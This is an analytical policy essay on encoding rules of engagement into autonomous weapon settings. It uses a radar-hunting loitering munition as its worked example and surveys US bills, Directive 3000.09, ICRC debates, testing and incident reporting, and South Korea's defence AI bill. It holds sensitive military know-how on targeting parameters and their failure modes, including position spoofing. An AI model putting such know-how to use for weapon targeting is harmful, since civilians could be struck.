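Rules of engagement are written for people who can make judgments. A sailor, for example, has to infer hostile intent. A fast boat heading for a warship may be full of explosives, or its skipper may not have noticed the ship. The sailor can call on the radio, fire a flare, watch whether the crew wave or crouch, and remember that fishing boats had crossed there every morning that week. A program might receive only speed, heading and distance. Engineers can write a rule such as "faster than 25 knots, within a kilometre, pointing at the ship", but that describes the boat's movement rather than the crew's intent. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 relied on criteria of this kind.

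Rules about who someone is are easier to program than rules about what someone is doing. Once the enemy's air-defence force has been declared hostile, a weapon only needs to recognise its radars. Autonomous weapons are therefore likely to suit a war between two armies better than a patrol among civilians, and the decision to declare a force hostile matters more when machines search for its members.

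The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that the rules on attacks bind people, and that a weapon can at most make factual determinations. On that view, a clause requiring a *system* to comply with the rules of engagement is shorthand for a duty on the people who design it, set it up and use it. Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate comes close to stating this duty explicitly, since a weapon's interfaces, doctrine and training would have to require commanders and operators to use it in accordance with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

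The clause in Schiff's bill on a commander's review is less carefully drafted, because it also covers "actions contravening applicable law, rules of engagement" or other laws. Software that could recognise such an action could hold fire instead. Read literally, the clause implies that a commander could review an unlawful attack and then let it proceed, which the drafters surely did not intend.

### From an order to a set of numbers

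Before a machine can follow a rule of engagement, someone has to turn the rule into values that the machine can check. Suppose a commander's troops are crossing a river. The commander allows units to attack the enemy's mobile air-defence radars in the next valley until the crossing is complete, but only after positively identifying them. The commander also forbids attacking medical units or anyone who has surrendered, and causing excessive civilian harm. A staff officer then programs a camera-guided loitering munition that will have no radio link after launch.

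| Words of the rule | Type of setting | Value that the officer enters |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's mobile air-defence radars | Target class | Image profiles of two types of radar vehicle |
| In the valley | Area | A box 6 km by 4 km |
| Until the crossing is complete | Time window | 05:00 to 06:00 |
| Not medical units | No-strike list | No attack within 300 m of one hospital and two clinics |
| Positively identified | Confidence threshold | A match score of at least 0.90 |
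| No excessive civilian harm | Condition for aborting | Break off if more than six people are visible within 50 m |

The table has no row for the ban on attacking people who have surrendered, because this munition has no setting for it. The munition's settings only partly capture each of the other parts of the rule.

The target class does not specify that the object belongs to the enemy. Both armies may own the same model of radar, and a burnt-out one may still match the profile. How well the profile identifies lawful targets depends on the sensor. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy, a loitering munition, detects radar signals and checks them against a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, so it detects the activity that makes the object a target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, can match camera images against features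 it has learned. Those features are only a proxy for the legally relevant fact, so the result depends on how closely a vehicle's appearance corresponds to its military role.

A box on a map does not record why the boundary was drawn, and it is only as accurate as the munition's navigation. If false satellite signals shift the munition's estimate of its position by 500 metres at right angles to the long sides, it will search a strip of 6 × 0.5 = 3 square kilometres outside the valley. The strip is an eighth the size of the area the commander approved, and nobody has checked it for civilians.

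The time window is fixed, so it can outlast the commander's permission, which ends when the troops finish crossing. If they finish at 05:25, the munition will keep searching for targets for another 35 minutes. Destroying a radar may also bring less military advantage by then, so civilian harm that was proportionate at 05:10 might be excessive at 05:50.

A no-strike list works badly for anything that moves, though it works well for buildings. Staff can add places to the list during an operation, but a munition without a data link keeps the copy it had at launch. Lists of approved targets go out of date in the same way. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation deploys elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require forces to keep reassessing a target until they attack, even if it is on an approved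 list.

The confidence threshold expresses a legal standard as a number, and countries disagree on the standard. By Sari's account, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Only Norway's standard converts easily into a number, anything above 0.5, and only if the score is a true probability. A raw match score usually isn't, for the same reasons that "95% accurate" is misleading. Sari argues that the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. But the officer has entered one figure for the whole valley, and may have taken it from an engineer who never saw the rule.

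The last setting is the crudest, because proportionality compares harm with advantage and the munition only counts people. A radar has a crew, so a munition that broke off whenever it saw a person would hardly ever attack. The officer has therefore allowed for a crew of up to six. If the crew numbers four, the munition would still attack with two farmers standing beside them, and it would not count a family inside the next house because its camera can't see them. But it would break off if it saw seven soldiers around a radar that was shooting down aircraft.

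### A surrender and an ambulance

At 05:40 a radar crew see tanks approaching, switch off the radar, climb out and hold up a white cloth. The munition finds the right type of vehicle inside the box, with a score of 0.96 and four people beside it. The deadline is still 20 minutes away, and the hospital is far from the vehicle. The attack is allowed under every setting, so the munition dives at the vehicle.

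A soldier watching the same picture would probably wait. The radar is still a lawful target, but the crew are not, so the soldier could let them walk away and then destroy it. A Harpy would not have hit them either, but only because it breaks off when the radar stops transmitting, whatever the crew's reason for switching it off. If they had surrendered with the radar still running, the Harpy would have continued its attack.

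Suppose instead that nobody surrenders, but an ambulance drives up to collect a wounded crew member. The munition dives again, because the no-strike list contains only buildings and the six people present, two medics and four crew, are within the limit. A lawyer could argue that the radar was a lawful target and that harm to the ambulance had to be weighed against the advantage of destroying the radar. But somebody has to make that judgement, and the munition dives without anyone having made it.

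A setting that aborts the attack when the weapon detects a red cross would not fully solve this, because dust may hide the emblem and an enemy may illegally paint one on a radar. A shorter search would help more. If ambulances use the valley road at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives during a one-hour search is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. For a ten-minute search, it is about 8%.

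These cases also show that the duty to comply is ambiguous. If "compliance" means staying within the settings, the munition complied both times. If it means following the commander's rule, the munition failed when it attacked the surrendering crew and probably failed again with the ambulance, and no manufacturer could guarantee that such failures will never happen. The law of armed conflict is less strict than that second reading. According to Sari, the diplomats who negotiated the main treaty rule on checking targets rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly as unrealistic, and instead required everything feasible. An officer who took every feasible precaution and still hit the ambulance would not have broken that rule. But this officer sent a munition without a link to search for an hour near a hospital road, and would have trouble showing that nothing better was feasible.

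### Whether the duty is circular

The executive branch writes the rules of engagement, so a statute that requires the executive's weapons to follow them seems to add no limit. Suppose the Secretary of Defense changed the permitted targets in a valley from "air-defence radars" to "any vehicle on the road". The staff would load the new target class, and the munition could then strike a farmer's lorry while complying with the rules of engagement. Because those rules are secret, the public would probably not learn of the change.

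The objection is correct that Congress would not be choosing what the rules of engagement forbid, and that the President could loosen them at any time. But the duty could affect which weapons the department buys. Rules of engagement normally bind troops, not manufacturers, but Schiff's bill applies whenever the department "designs, tests, develops, procures, deploys, or uses" a covered weapon, and extends to rules of engagement that are "reasonably expected to be applicable". A munition whose search area is fixed at the factory could not comply with a rule that confines attacks to one valley, so the department would have reason not to buy it.

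In practice, this would be a duty to buy weapons that commanders can restrict. Some makers already leave such choices to the customer. Sari notes that Rafael leaves it to the user's policy and rules of engagement whether its SPICE-250 bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target. Testers could check for this flexibility by seeing whether a crew can enter the rules from several past operations. But the department would decide which future rules are "reasonably expected". The bill's clause on continuous monitoring is also incomplete, since it aims to keep weapons compliant with American and international law but does not mention changes to the rules of engagement.

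A statutory duty would also make departures from the rules easier to investigate. Without a statute, the department can treat a munition's strike outside its permitted area as a technical fault, whereas a soldier who ignores an order commits an offence. Schiff's bill would require records detailed enough to review compliance after each engagement. The Senate committee's framework would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Investigators could then compare the strike with the rule, even if the executive wrote the rule.

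Section 1048 of the defence bill that the committee sent to the full US Senate in June 2026 would require the Secretary to report to Congress annually for five years on the rules of engagement in force during the previous calendar year. The report would explain every change to the standing rules and include the revised text. It would also describe the additional rules issued by combatant commanders, and list each declared hostile force that troops could attack without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. For each force, the Secretary would have to give the legal basis for the declaration and the risk the force poses to Americans or US territory.

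The list of hostile forces may be the most useful part for autonomous weapons, because a machine could most easily be sent to find members of those forces. But section 1048 does not mention autonomous weapons. It covers rules issued by combatant commanders and would not include the numbers a staff officer enters for one valley. The main report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, where most of the detail would probably go.

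The reports would also arrive late. If the section became law in December 2026, a preliminary report would be due within 270 days of enactment but would cover only 2025 and 2026. The first yearly report would be due on 15 March 2028, so a rule that a commander loosened on 2 January 2027 could be in force for more than 14 months before the committees heard of it. By contrast, the department must notify them of a change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days.

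Section 1048 would also require the Secretary, the department's general counsel and the top uniformed lawyer of each service to certify that legal officers have reviewed all the rules and found them consistent with the law of armed conflict. Requiring these officials to sign should make it harder to issue a plainly unlawful rule. However, the signatories are not independent of the executive. Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025.

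The best reply to the circularity objection is that the same clause requires compliance with the law of armed conflict, which the President cannot change by order. Lorries as a class are not military objectives, so a rule allowing attacks on "any vehicle on the road" would violate that law however the Secretary worded it. The statute therefore sets an outer limit, but the executive's own lawyers would usually decide what that limit means, including the disputed question of whether a human must assess each attack.

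### Whether the law requires a human assessment of each attack

The dispute centres on the duty to verify targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that its targets are military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Sari notes that the duty is also recognised as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

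The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to machines. Users of an autonomous weapon must therefore assess in advance every strike it could make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active, and allow for relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. In the valley, the officer would have to be satisfied at 05:00 that anything the munition might attack before 06:00 would be a lawful target at the moment of impact. An ambulance on a road near a hospital is easy to foresee, so the officer could not launch with these settings.

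The ICRC considers such an assessment possible only under strict limits on where and when the weapon operates and what it targets. It wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, and to ban those that target people, whose status can change quickly before a strike. It also has doubts about targeting objects that are military only because of their current use, such as a house with a command post inside, since a general target profile can't capture that context.

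Sari argues that the ICRC's position is inconsistent. Verification has four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether a thing is legally a target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that thing. Before launch, an officer can decide that enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, but cannot confirm that the vehicle the munition will later find is a radar and not a lorry. The weapon has to make that check. If the law reserved every legal assessment for humans, no autonomous weapon could comply. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

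Sari would therefore drop the absolute rule and ask whether a machine can perform each part of the task to the standard the law sets for people. The treaty places the duty on those who plan or decide on an attack, but does not specify what instruments they may use. It also requires a person or object to be presumed civilian in case of doubt, and a weapon can apply that presumption by holding fire when its confidence is too low. Sari adds that the French text, unlike the English, uses a phrase that is not limited to human beings. This is weak evidence, since the negotiators of the 1970s were very unlikely to have had software in mind.

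Sari concludes that, other things being equal, people must take part in verifying a target if they could feasibly do it with more confidence than the machine. But if human involvement would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, the law might allow a capable enough system to do all the verification, provided that the benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

Proportionality is harder to automate. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the harm from an attack before there is a particular target, so with an autonomous weapon this duty arises only after launch. The weapon could send its data back to a person, which takes time and requires a communications link. It could weigh the harm itself, but there is near-universal agreement that current systems cannot make that judgment. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which is technically easier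 but makes the weapon much less useful. The officer's head count is a poor version of this option because it detects only some of the people at risk.

The ICRC has a partial answer to the charge of inconsistency. When a ship's gun fires at missiles over an empty sea, everything that matches the profile is a military objective, so a person can judge all the targets in advance and the machine only has to measure speed and heading. The ICRC already accepts that machines may carry out such technical tasks. Sari replies that matching sensor data to a profile is part of legal verification, but in this case both positions would allow the gun to fire.

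The two readings differ greatly over farmland. Under the ICRC's reading, better software cannot replace the human assessment, so the officer must shrink the search area and the time window until a person can vouch for every possible strike. Under Sari's, a sufficiently reliable munition could search the valley for the full hour. Sari's reading follows the treaty's wording more closely, but it depends on knowing how reliable the weapon is in that valley against an enemy trying to deceive it. A statute that only requires compliance with the law of armed conflict would let Pentagon lawyers choose between the two readings.

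Diplomats have not settled the question either. The June 2026 draft from the expert group in Geneva called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean that a person must make the assessment, or only that a person must be accountable for it.

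## Showing that a weapon complies: review, testing, records and waivers

Pentagon lawyers first apply their preferred reading of the law to a weapon's design, years before a staff officer marks an area on a map for its use. A loitering munition that searches for radars has to pass several checks before it reaches that officer. The people who run these checks decide much of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means in practice, and they rarely publish their decisions.

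### Which weapons skip the senior review

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and three again before fielding. Four groups of weapons skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that stop sudden or massed attacks on staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles, and that fire only at objects, such as missiles
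- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The directive does not apply at all to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed drones or cyber tools.

A munition that can dive only at vehicles a soldier has approved therefore does not need the review. If its maker adds a mode in which it dives at the first matching target without a soldier's approval, it needs the senior officials' approval, even if the unit has orders never to use that mode.

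Section 1647 of the Senate committee's defence bill, which had not become law by 8 December, has a longer list of exemptions. It would exempt supervised interceptors wherever they are, not only when they protect bases and crewed platforms. It would also exempt a weapon that homes in on one target that a person designated at or before launch, as long as the weapon does not have to choose among potential targets. The committee dropped the Coons–Reed exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors.

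An exclusion in the section's definitions could matter more than the list. Under it, a weapon is not autonomous "solely because it employs autonomous terminal guidance" (steering in the last part of its flight) to find a class of target that an operator designated before launch. The munition's maker could argue that an officer who enters "this type of radar" has designated a class, and that the munition is therefore not an autonomous weapon.

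That argument should fail. An hour's search is not the last part of a flight, and the exemption for single designated targets would have little purpose if designating a whole class were enough. The section also covers AI that helps to acquire a target in a lethal engagement, so the munition's image classifier would need a review even if the munition itself did not. But an older seeker that follows fixed rules and uses no AI might not need one.

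### The legal review

A Pentagon lawyer reviews every new weapon, whether or not it needs senior approval. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states party to the protocol to review new weapons. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon has required such reviews since 1974. The lawyer checks whether any rule bans the weapon outright, whether its design causes needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could direct it at a military target.

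Few munitions fail the last test, because most can be aimed at a lawful target somewhere. A radar-hunting munition that often mistook lorries for radars might still be lawful over a desert with no lorries. The result therefore depends heavily on how the armed service describes the intended use, and a review for desert warfare does not settle whether a commander may use the munition over farmland.

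The directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding. At the first review, lawyers have only a description of the weapon because there are no test results yet. At the second, they can ask how often the munition selected the wrong vehicle, so the later review matters more for a weapon that relies on a learned classifier.

The Coons–Reed bill would put both reviews into statute but let the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering waive the later one for a weapon deployed in a "real-world conflict" or for a "compelling national interest". It allows a waiver "for longer than one year", though the drafters presumably meant no longer than one year. The committee left this waiver out of section 1647. The directive, by contrast, makes the legal review the only part of the process that nobody may waive.

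### Who approves the weapon

The directive requires the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve a weapon before formal development. They review its design, the risk to bystanders and the test plans. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. This time the officials review whether tests and training have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the finished weapon. The policy office neither develops nor buys weapons, so its approval is a check on the offices that do.

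Schiff's bill keeps these officials and requires them to verify each point jointly. Section 1647 gives the decision to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering or someone else the Secretary picks. Whoever decides must consult the vice chairman. Most of the criteria come from the directive, but one official would replace three, as in the Coons–Reed bill. The policy office would lose its role, and the section would not stop the Secretary from picking the head of the office that wants the munition.

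The section does add a useful requirement that the design be able to "accommodate varying levels of human oversight without requiring redesign". A munition that could operate only autonomously would fail, while one that also let a soldier approve each target could pass. Gillibrand's bill would instead make manufacturers remove the autonomous mode.

The House's bill updated Pentagon policies on autonomous weapons but did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight, according to Rocco in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

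### The chief tester's certificate

Kelly's bill relies instead on a certificate from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for any weapon that can search for targets without supervision. Congress created this office in 1983, after complaints that the services were too lenient in testing their own weapons. The Director reports directly to the Secretary, and on major programmes also tells Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. At present the department can buy a weapon despite a bad report, but Kelly's bill would give the Director a veto.

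The Director is independent of the offices that buy weapons, but the President can dismiss any Director who refuses to sign. As a tester, the Director can measure whether an operator's abort order arrives in time. But certifying that a munition complies with the whole act, including the requirement that it operate consistently with the law of armed conflict, is closer to a lawyer's work.

The bill requires a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to try to jam, spoof and manipulate the weapon before the Director decides. It does not require a review before development, so unless the directive's earlier review stays in place, a company could spend years on a munition that the Director then refuses. The bill also has no waiver, so even in a war the department could not lawfully field the munition without the certificate.

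The Director would have 18 months to publish test standards, but the duty to certify would apply from enactment, so a munition ready in the first year might need a certificate before the standards were published. The certificate would also have to show that the weapon meets "the reliability standards of the Department", which the department can set as it likes.

Those standards would need to set an acceptable error rate and a level of confidence, neither of which the directive or the bill specifies. If the munition picks a wrong vehicle in 1 of every 100 engagements, the chance that 50 trials reveal no mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61%. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100, testers need 299 trials in a row without an error. For 1 in 1,000, they need almost 3,000. Testers will not fire that many munitions, so they will rely on simulations and recorded video, and the result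 will depend on how closely these resemble the battlefield.

Schiff's bill would make some of these tests more realistic by requiring them to include civilians and their likely reactions. A munition that performs well on an empty range may do much worse on a road where farmers stop to look at a radar.

The testing office may be too small for all this work. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Kelly's bill authorises no extra money for the new work.

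Congress had not settled the proposed cut by mid-November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting markup on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists priorities for additional money, such as munitions, drones and shipbuilding. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include testing. The defence bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published on 8 December has a section on the office's deputy directors and annual reports. Its drafters evidently expect the office to survive, although a defence authorisation act does not itself supply the money.

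| Text | Who decides before development | Who decides before fielding | What officials may waive | When the approval stops being enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | The senior review, but not the legal review | After a substantial change |
| Kelly's bill | Nobody | The chief tester | Nothing | Unclear; retesting after a "significant" change |
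| Schiff's bill | The same officials as under the directive | The same officials as under the directive | Nothing in its section on reviews | After a material change |
| Coons–Reed bill | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | The same official, after consulting the vice chairman | The updated legal review | After three years |
| Section 1647 | The same under secretary or the Secretary's designee, after consulting the vice chairman | The same | Nothing expressly, but a clause on crises may have a similar effect | After three years |

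### After a software change

The approved munition will soon change. In the earlier example, an update let the classifier catch 98% of hostile contacts instead of 95%, but doubled its false alarms. Officials then have to decide whether the munition is still the weapon they approved.

The directive requires testers to rerun software tests after changes, check that critical safety features still work, and look for new operating states. An operating state is something the weapon can be doing, such as searching, tracking, diving or breaking off an attack. The state transition matrix is a table of what makes the weapon move from one state to another. If an update let the munition resume its search after breaking off an attack, the matrix would have a new entry, and the Director could order another operational test of the whole system.

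This method works well for conventional software, but it could miss the change to the classifier. The munition still searches, tracks, and dives when the score passes the same threshold, but it dives at the wrong vehicles more often. A tester would catch this by measuring the false-alarm rate again, but the safety check requires this only if somebody has listed that rate as a critical safety feature.

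Schiff's bill deals with the problem most directly. It would require new reviews of a variant before development and before fielding if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differed materially from those of the approved weapon. The directive has a similar rule for substantial differences. Kelly's bill would require retesting after any "significant software update or change in operational environment", so moving the munition from desert to farmland should count. But the retesting duty is part of a certificate that the Director signs before fielding, and the bill does not make clear whether the certificate lapses if a later version fails retesting.

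Under the Coons–Reed bill and section 1647, an approval lasts for three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant". A maker that updates its software every two weeks would issue about 78 versions in that time. Each might be substantially similar to the one before, even if the last differed greatly from the first. The texts do not specify which earlier version officials should compare a new one with. Both would require monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and under section 1647 testers also check later changes as the Director directs. Whether these checks prevent gradual drift may depend on whether the Director has enough time to notice it.

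The three-year limit affects older weapons. Both texts require a new review for any weapon that officials approved or exempted under the directive and that lacks a valid approval under the new law. No weapon would have that approval on the day of enactment, so all of these older weapons would need a new review. The texts set no deadline for the reviews and do not require units to stop using the weapons in the meantime.

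### Waivers and the missing numbers

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to report each waiver to the defence committees, but not to the public.

Section 1647 has no waiver of this kind, but its closing clause may have a similar effect. Under that clause, nothing in the section is to be read as preventing the "rapid development and deployment" of military systems that rely on AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. A department lawyer could argue that a six-month review prevents rapid deployment and is therefore not required. The better reading is probably that officials must still review the munition, but quickly, since a law on weapons would have little purpose if it did not apply in war. The clause is looser than the directive's waiver in that it does not name anyone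 who must declare a crisis, sign a decision or notify Congress.

The same clause describes the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures and needs less direct oversight. It sets no end date and no test of maturity, so the duties would stay in force until Congress repealed them, although a Secretary could cite that wording to justify doing less.

There appears to be no public count of the weapons that officials have approved, refused or excused from review. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. The defence committees should now know more from the department's yearly reports and waiver notices, but they do not have to publish it.

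Even a published count of reviews would be hard to interpret. Two reviews in ten years could mean that the department had built very few autonomous weapons, or that the services had classified most of them as semi-autonomous or exempt, so that the reviewers never saw them. To know which, an outsider would need a list of the weapons that skipped the review and the reason for each. Kelly's bill would require regular reports to Congress summarising the autonomous weapons in development and in service, but not this list.

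### Records of engagements

After a unit uses the munition, investigators need to know what the munition's sensors detected and why it dived. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit but, unlike the bills, it does not expressly require a record of each engagement. Kelly's bill requires, to the maximum extent practicable, records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions that are good enough for a later review. Section 1647 does much the same. Schiff's bill has no such qualifier and also requires records of the accountable commander's actions.

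A loitering munition destroys its own records when it explodes. It could transmit them first, but a 200-kilobyte image takes 16 seconds to send over a 100-kilobit-per-second link, and the final dive in the earlier example lasted only 10 seconds. The munition could send a smaller picture with its position and match score, or start transmitting while it was still tracking the vehicle. Neither will work if the enemy is jamming the link. A recorder tough enough to survive the blast would add weight, and troops would have to recover it from enemy territory.

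The unit can at least keep what it knew at launch, including the software version, the target profile, the search area and the name of the officer who entered them. For the munition that dived at the surrendering radar crew, these records would show that the officer had allowed an hour's search without a link, but not whether a white cloth was visible in the picture. The department could argue under Kelly's wording that recording the picture was not practicable, but under Schiff's it would have trouble defending a munition that recorded nothing of its last minute.

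### The incident repository

Kelly's bill would create a central repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI, and the committee copied most of it into section 1647. The services would have to report malfunctions that affect the use of force, unexpected behaviour, and failures in the interaction between human and machine that affect control. Schiff's bill would have the chief tester run the repository, whereas Kelly's bill and section 1647 give that job to the Secretary.

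The services would also have to report when a system "selected or engaged" a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. If a munition selects an ambulance and the soldier rejects the target, that is still an incident. These reports are probably the most valuable part of the repository. If crews catch 19 of every 20 wrong selections, a record of strikes alone will contain only one in 20 of the software's mistakes. Engineers who see all 20 can find the fault much sooner, perhaps before an ambulance is hit.

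The duty depends on what counts as selecting a target. The classifier in the earlier example raised about five false alarms for every 100 contacts. If each alarm counts as a selection, crews will have to file reports all day and will soon stop taking them seriously, unless the system logs alarms automatically. But if the software misclassifies an ambulance as a radar, the log will record a radar, so a person still has to check the images afterwards.

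Both texts require the Secretary to model the reporting on aviation safety systems, as far as practicable. The best-known American one is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before anyone else studies the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally imposes no penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

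The system works partly because pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that punishes them. The military repository would lack that separation if the Secretary, who is responsible for both buying weapons and disciplining troops, also held the reports. Both texts protect operators from reprisal for raising concerns about a weapon's reliability or interface, but neither offers leniency to a soldier who reports having approved a wrong target. The Secretary could add immunity when writing the procedures. Without it, the repository will probably receive many reports of broken sensors and few of human error.

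Section 1647 exempts supervised interceptors from its reviews but, usefully, not from reporting to its repository. A battery like the Patriot units of 2003, whose software classified a friendly jet as a missile, could skip the review but would still have to report the error. Such reports would have to reach other crews to be useful, and the section requires the department to circulate appropriate findings.

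Kelly would also give the defence committees a classified briefing on the repository twice a year, but the committee left this out. Section 1647 of its bill also omits his proposed office to coordinate investigations of civilian harm, although another section asks for a report on the Pentagon's existing instruction on that subject. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps in protecting civilians remain despite the Senate's efforts.

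### What follows from a breach

An official who approves a munition without the required tests runs much less risk than a soldier who disobeys an order. An officer might in theory be charged with dereliction of duty, and a civilian might lose a job, but only if their superiors want to pursue it, and those superiors may be the people who wanted the munition quickly.

Congress could penalise a breach by refusing to fund any weapon that lacks the required approval. It often uses funding to enforce its demands. The committee's bill restricts travel funds for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in two separate sections, and withholds other money until the department delivers certain reports. But section 1647 attaches no such condition to the reviews that the same under secretary would run. Kelly's bill does not attach one either, although it clearly prohibits fielding an uncertified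 weapon.

A funding condition would have more force than an ordinary duty. Federal officials who spend money that Congress has not made available break the Antideficiency Act and must report the violation to the President and Congress. A knowing violation is a crime, though prosecutions are practically unknown. Committees can also hold hearings, delay the promotions of senior officers or ask the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. All of this depends on legislators learning of a violation and caring enough to act.

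### Why courts seldom decide

Almost nobody can bring the case, because a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A citizen who objects to an uncertified munition has no such injury, and neither does a taxpayer. The people most at risk live near foreign battlefields and usually don't learn about the weapon until it is used there.

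Victims and their families have sued over other attacks. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to judge whether the government had been wrong to destroy a Sudanese factory with cruise missiles. It treated the decision as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress. In 2017, the same court dismissed *Jaber v. United States*, a case over a drone strike in Yemen.

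The closest precedent for an automated weapon is *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which had the highly automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Families sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis, but the court dismissed the claims against both. The law that allows people to sue the government for negligence excludes the military's combatant activities in wartime, and the court held that the same policy protected the companies.

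*Feres v. United States* (1950) separately bars American troops and their families from suing the government for injuries that arise from military service. So the family of the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot battery in 2003 could not have used a negligence claim to make a judge examine the battery's software.

A dispute over a missing certificate would be easier for a judge than any of these cases, because the only question is whether the Director signed one. The most likely plaintiff may be a rival manufacturer, since a company that loses a contract can challenge the award without having to prove anything about a battlefield. Even that challenge might be premature, because Kelly's bill bars the department from fielding an uncertified weapon but not from buying one.

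## How other countries set the requirement

Britain, France and Japan set their limits on autonomous weapons in policy documents, as the United States does, and their governments can change those documents without a vote in parliament. South Korea may move to a statute, as a bill on military AI has been before its National Assembly since January 2026. The European Union already has a binding clause on human control of autonomous weapons, but it limits which research projects can receive EU money and does not bind armies.

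General AI laws do little to regulate human intervention in autonomous weapons. The South Korean and EU laws require human oversight of risky civilian systems but exempt the military.

### South Korea's defence AI bill

South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Five days later, 33 legislators submitted a separate bill for the armed forces, provisionally called the Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence. They argued that the Basic Act leaves out defence, so no statute regulated how the military develops and operates AI or manages its safety, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). The bill would set up a national strategy for defence AI and a legal framework for its "safe and responsible use".

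Yu Yong-weon of the opposition People Power Party and Boo Seung-chan of the ruling Democratic Party proposed the bill together. Having sponsors from both main parties should help its chances. Lokmat Times (2026), drawing on the Yonhap news agency, describes the bill mainly as a way of promoting AI in defence research. The Coons–Reed bill in the US Senate has a similar double purpose.

Neither account mentions a duty to keep a human able to intervene, to keep the operator informed or to follow the rules of engagement. Both accounts are short, so the bill may well contain such duties. But legislators could write a framework for "safe and responsible use" that leaves all three to later rules. South Korean acts usually leave detail to a presidential decree, which the cabinet approves without a parliamentary vote, and ministries issue their own ordinances and internal orders under the decree.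 The act might state the duty to keep a gun under human control only briefly, with somewhat more in the decree and most of the detail in an order that the defence ministry never publishes.

On 7 October 2026, the ministry told the National Assembly's defence committee that it was aiming to have the bill enacted by the end of the year (이, 2026, *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정*). It had already created a Defence AI Planning Bureau and an assistant minister's post to coordinate AI from purchase to use. The bureau would be the obvious body to draft the detailed rules.

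Meanwhile, the government's 2027 budget would raise spending on equipment by 13.8%, to 22.7 trillion won, with drones and defences against drones among the priorities. In October the army announced that it had trained with AI, robots and uncrewed vehicles alongside ordinary troops.

In November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the government, gave some support to the idea of a defence statute. Its general principle is that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and it had reason to want fewer new laws because 477 bills mentioning AI had reached the National Assembly in about 29 months. The committee made an exception for defence and national security, where it wants the government to consider a separate law first, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee is therefore asking the defence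 ministry to close the gap, but it has not specified what the ministry should put there.

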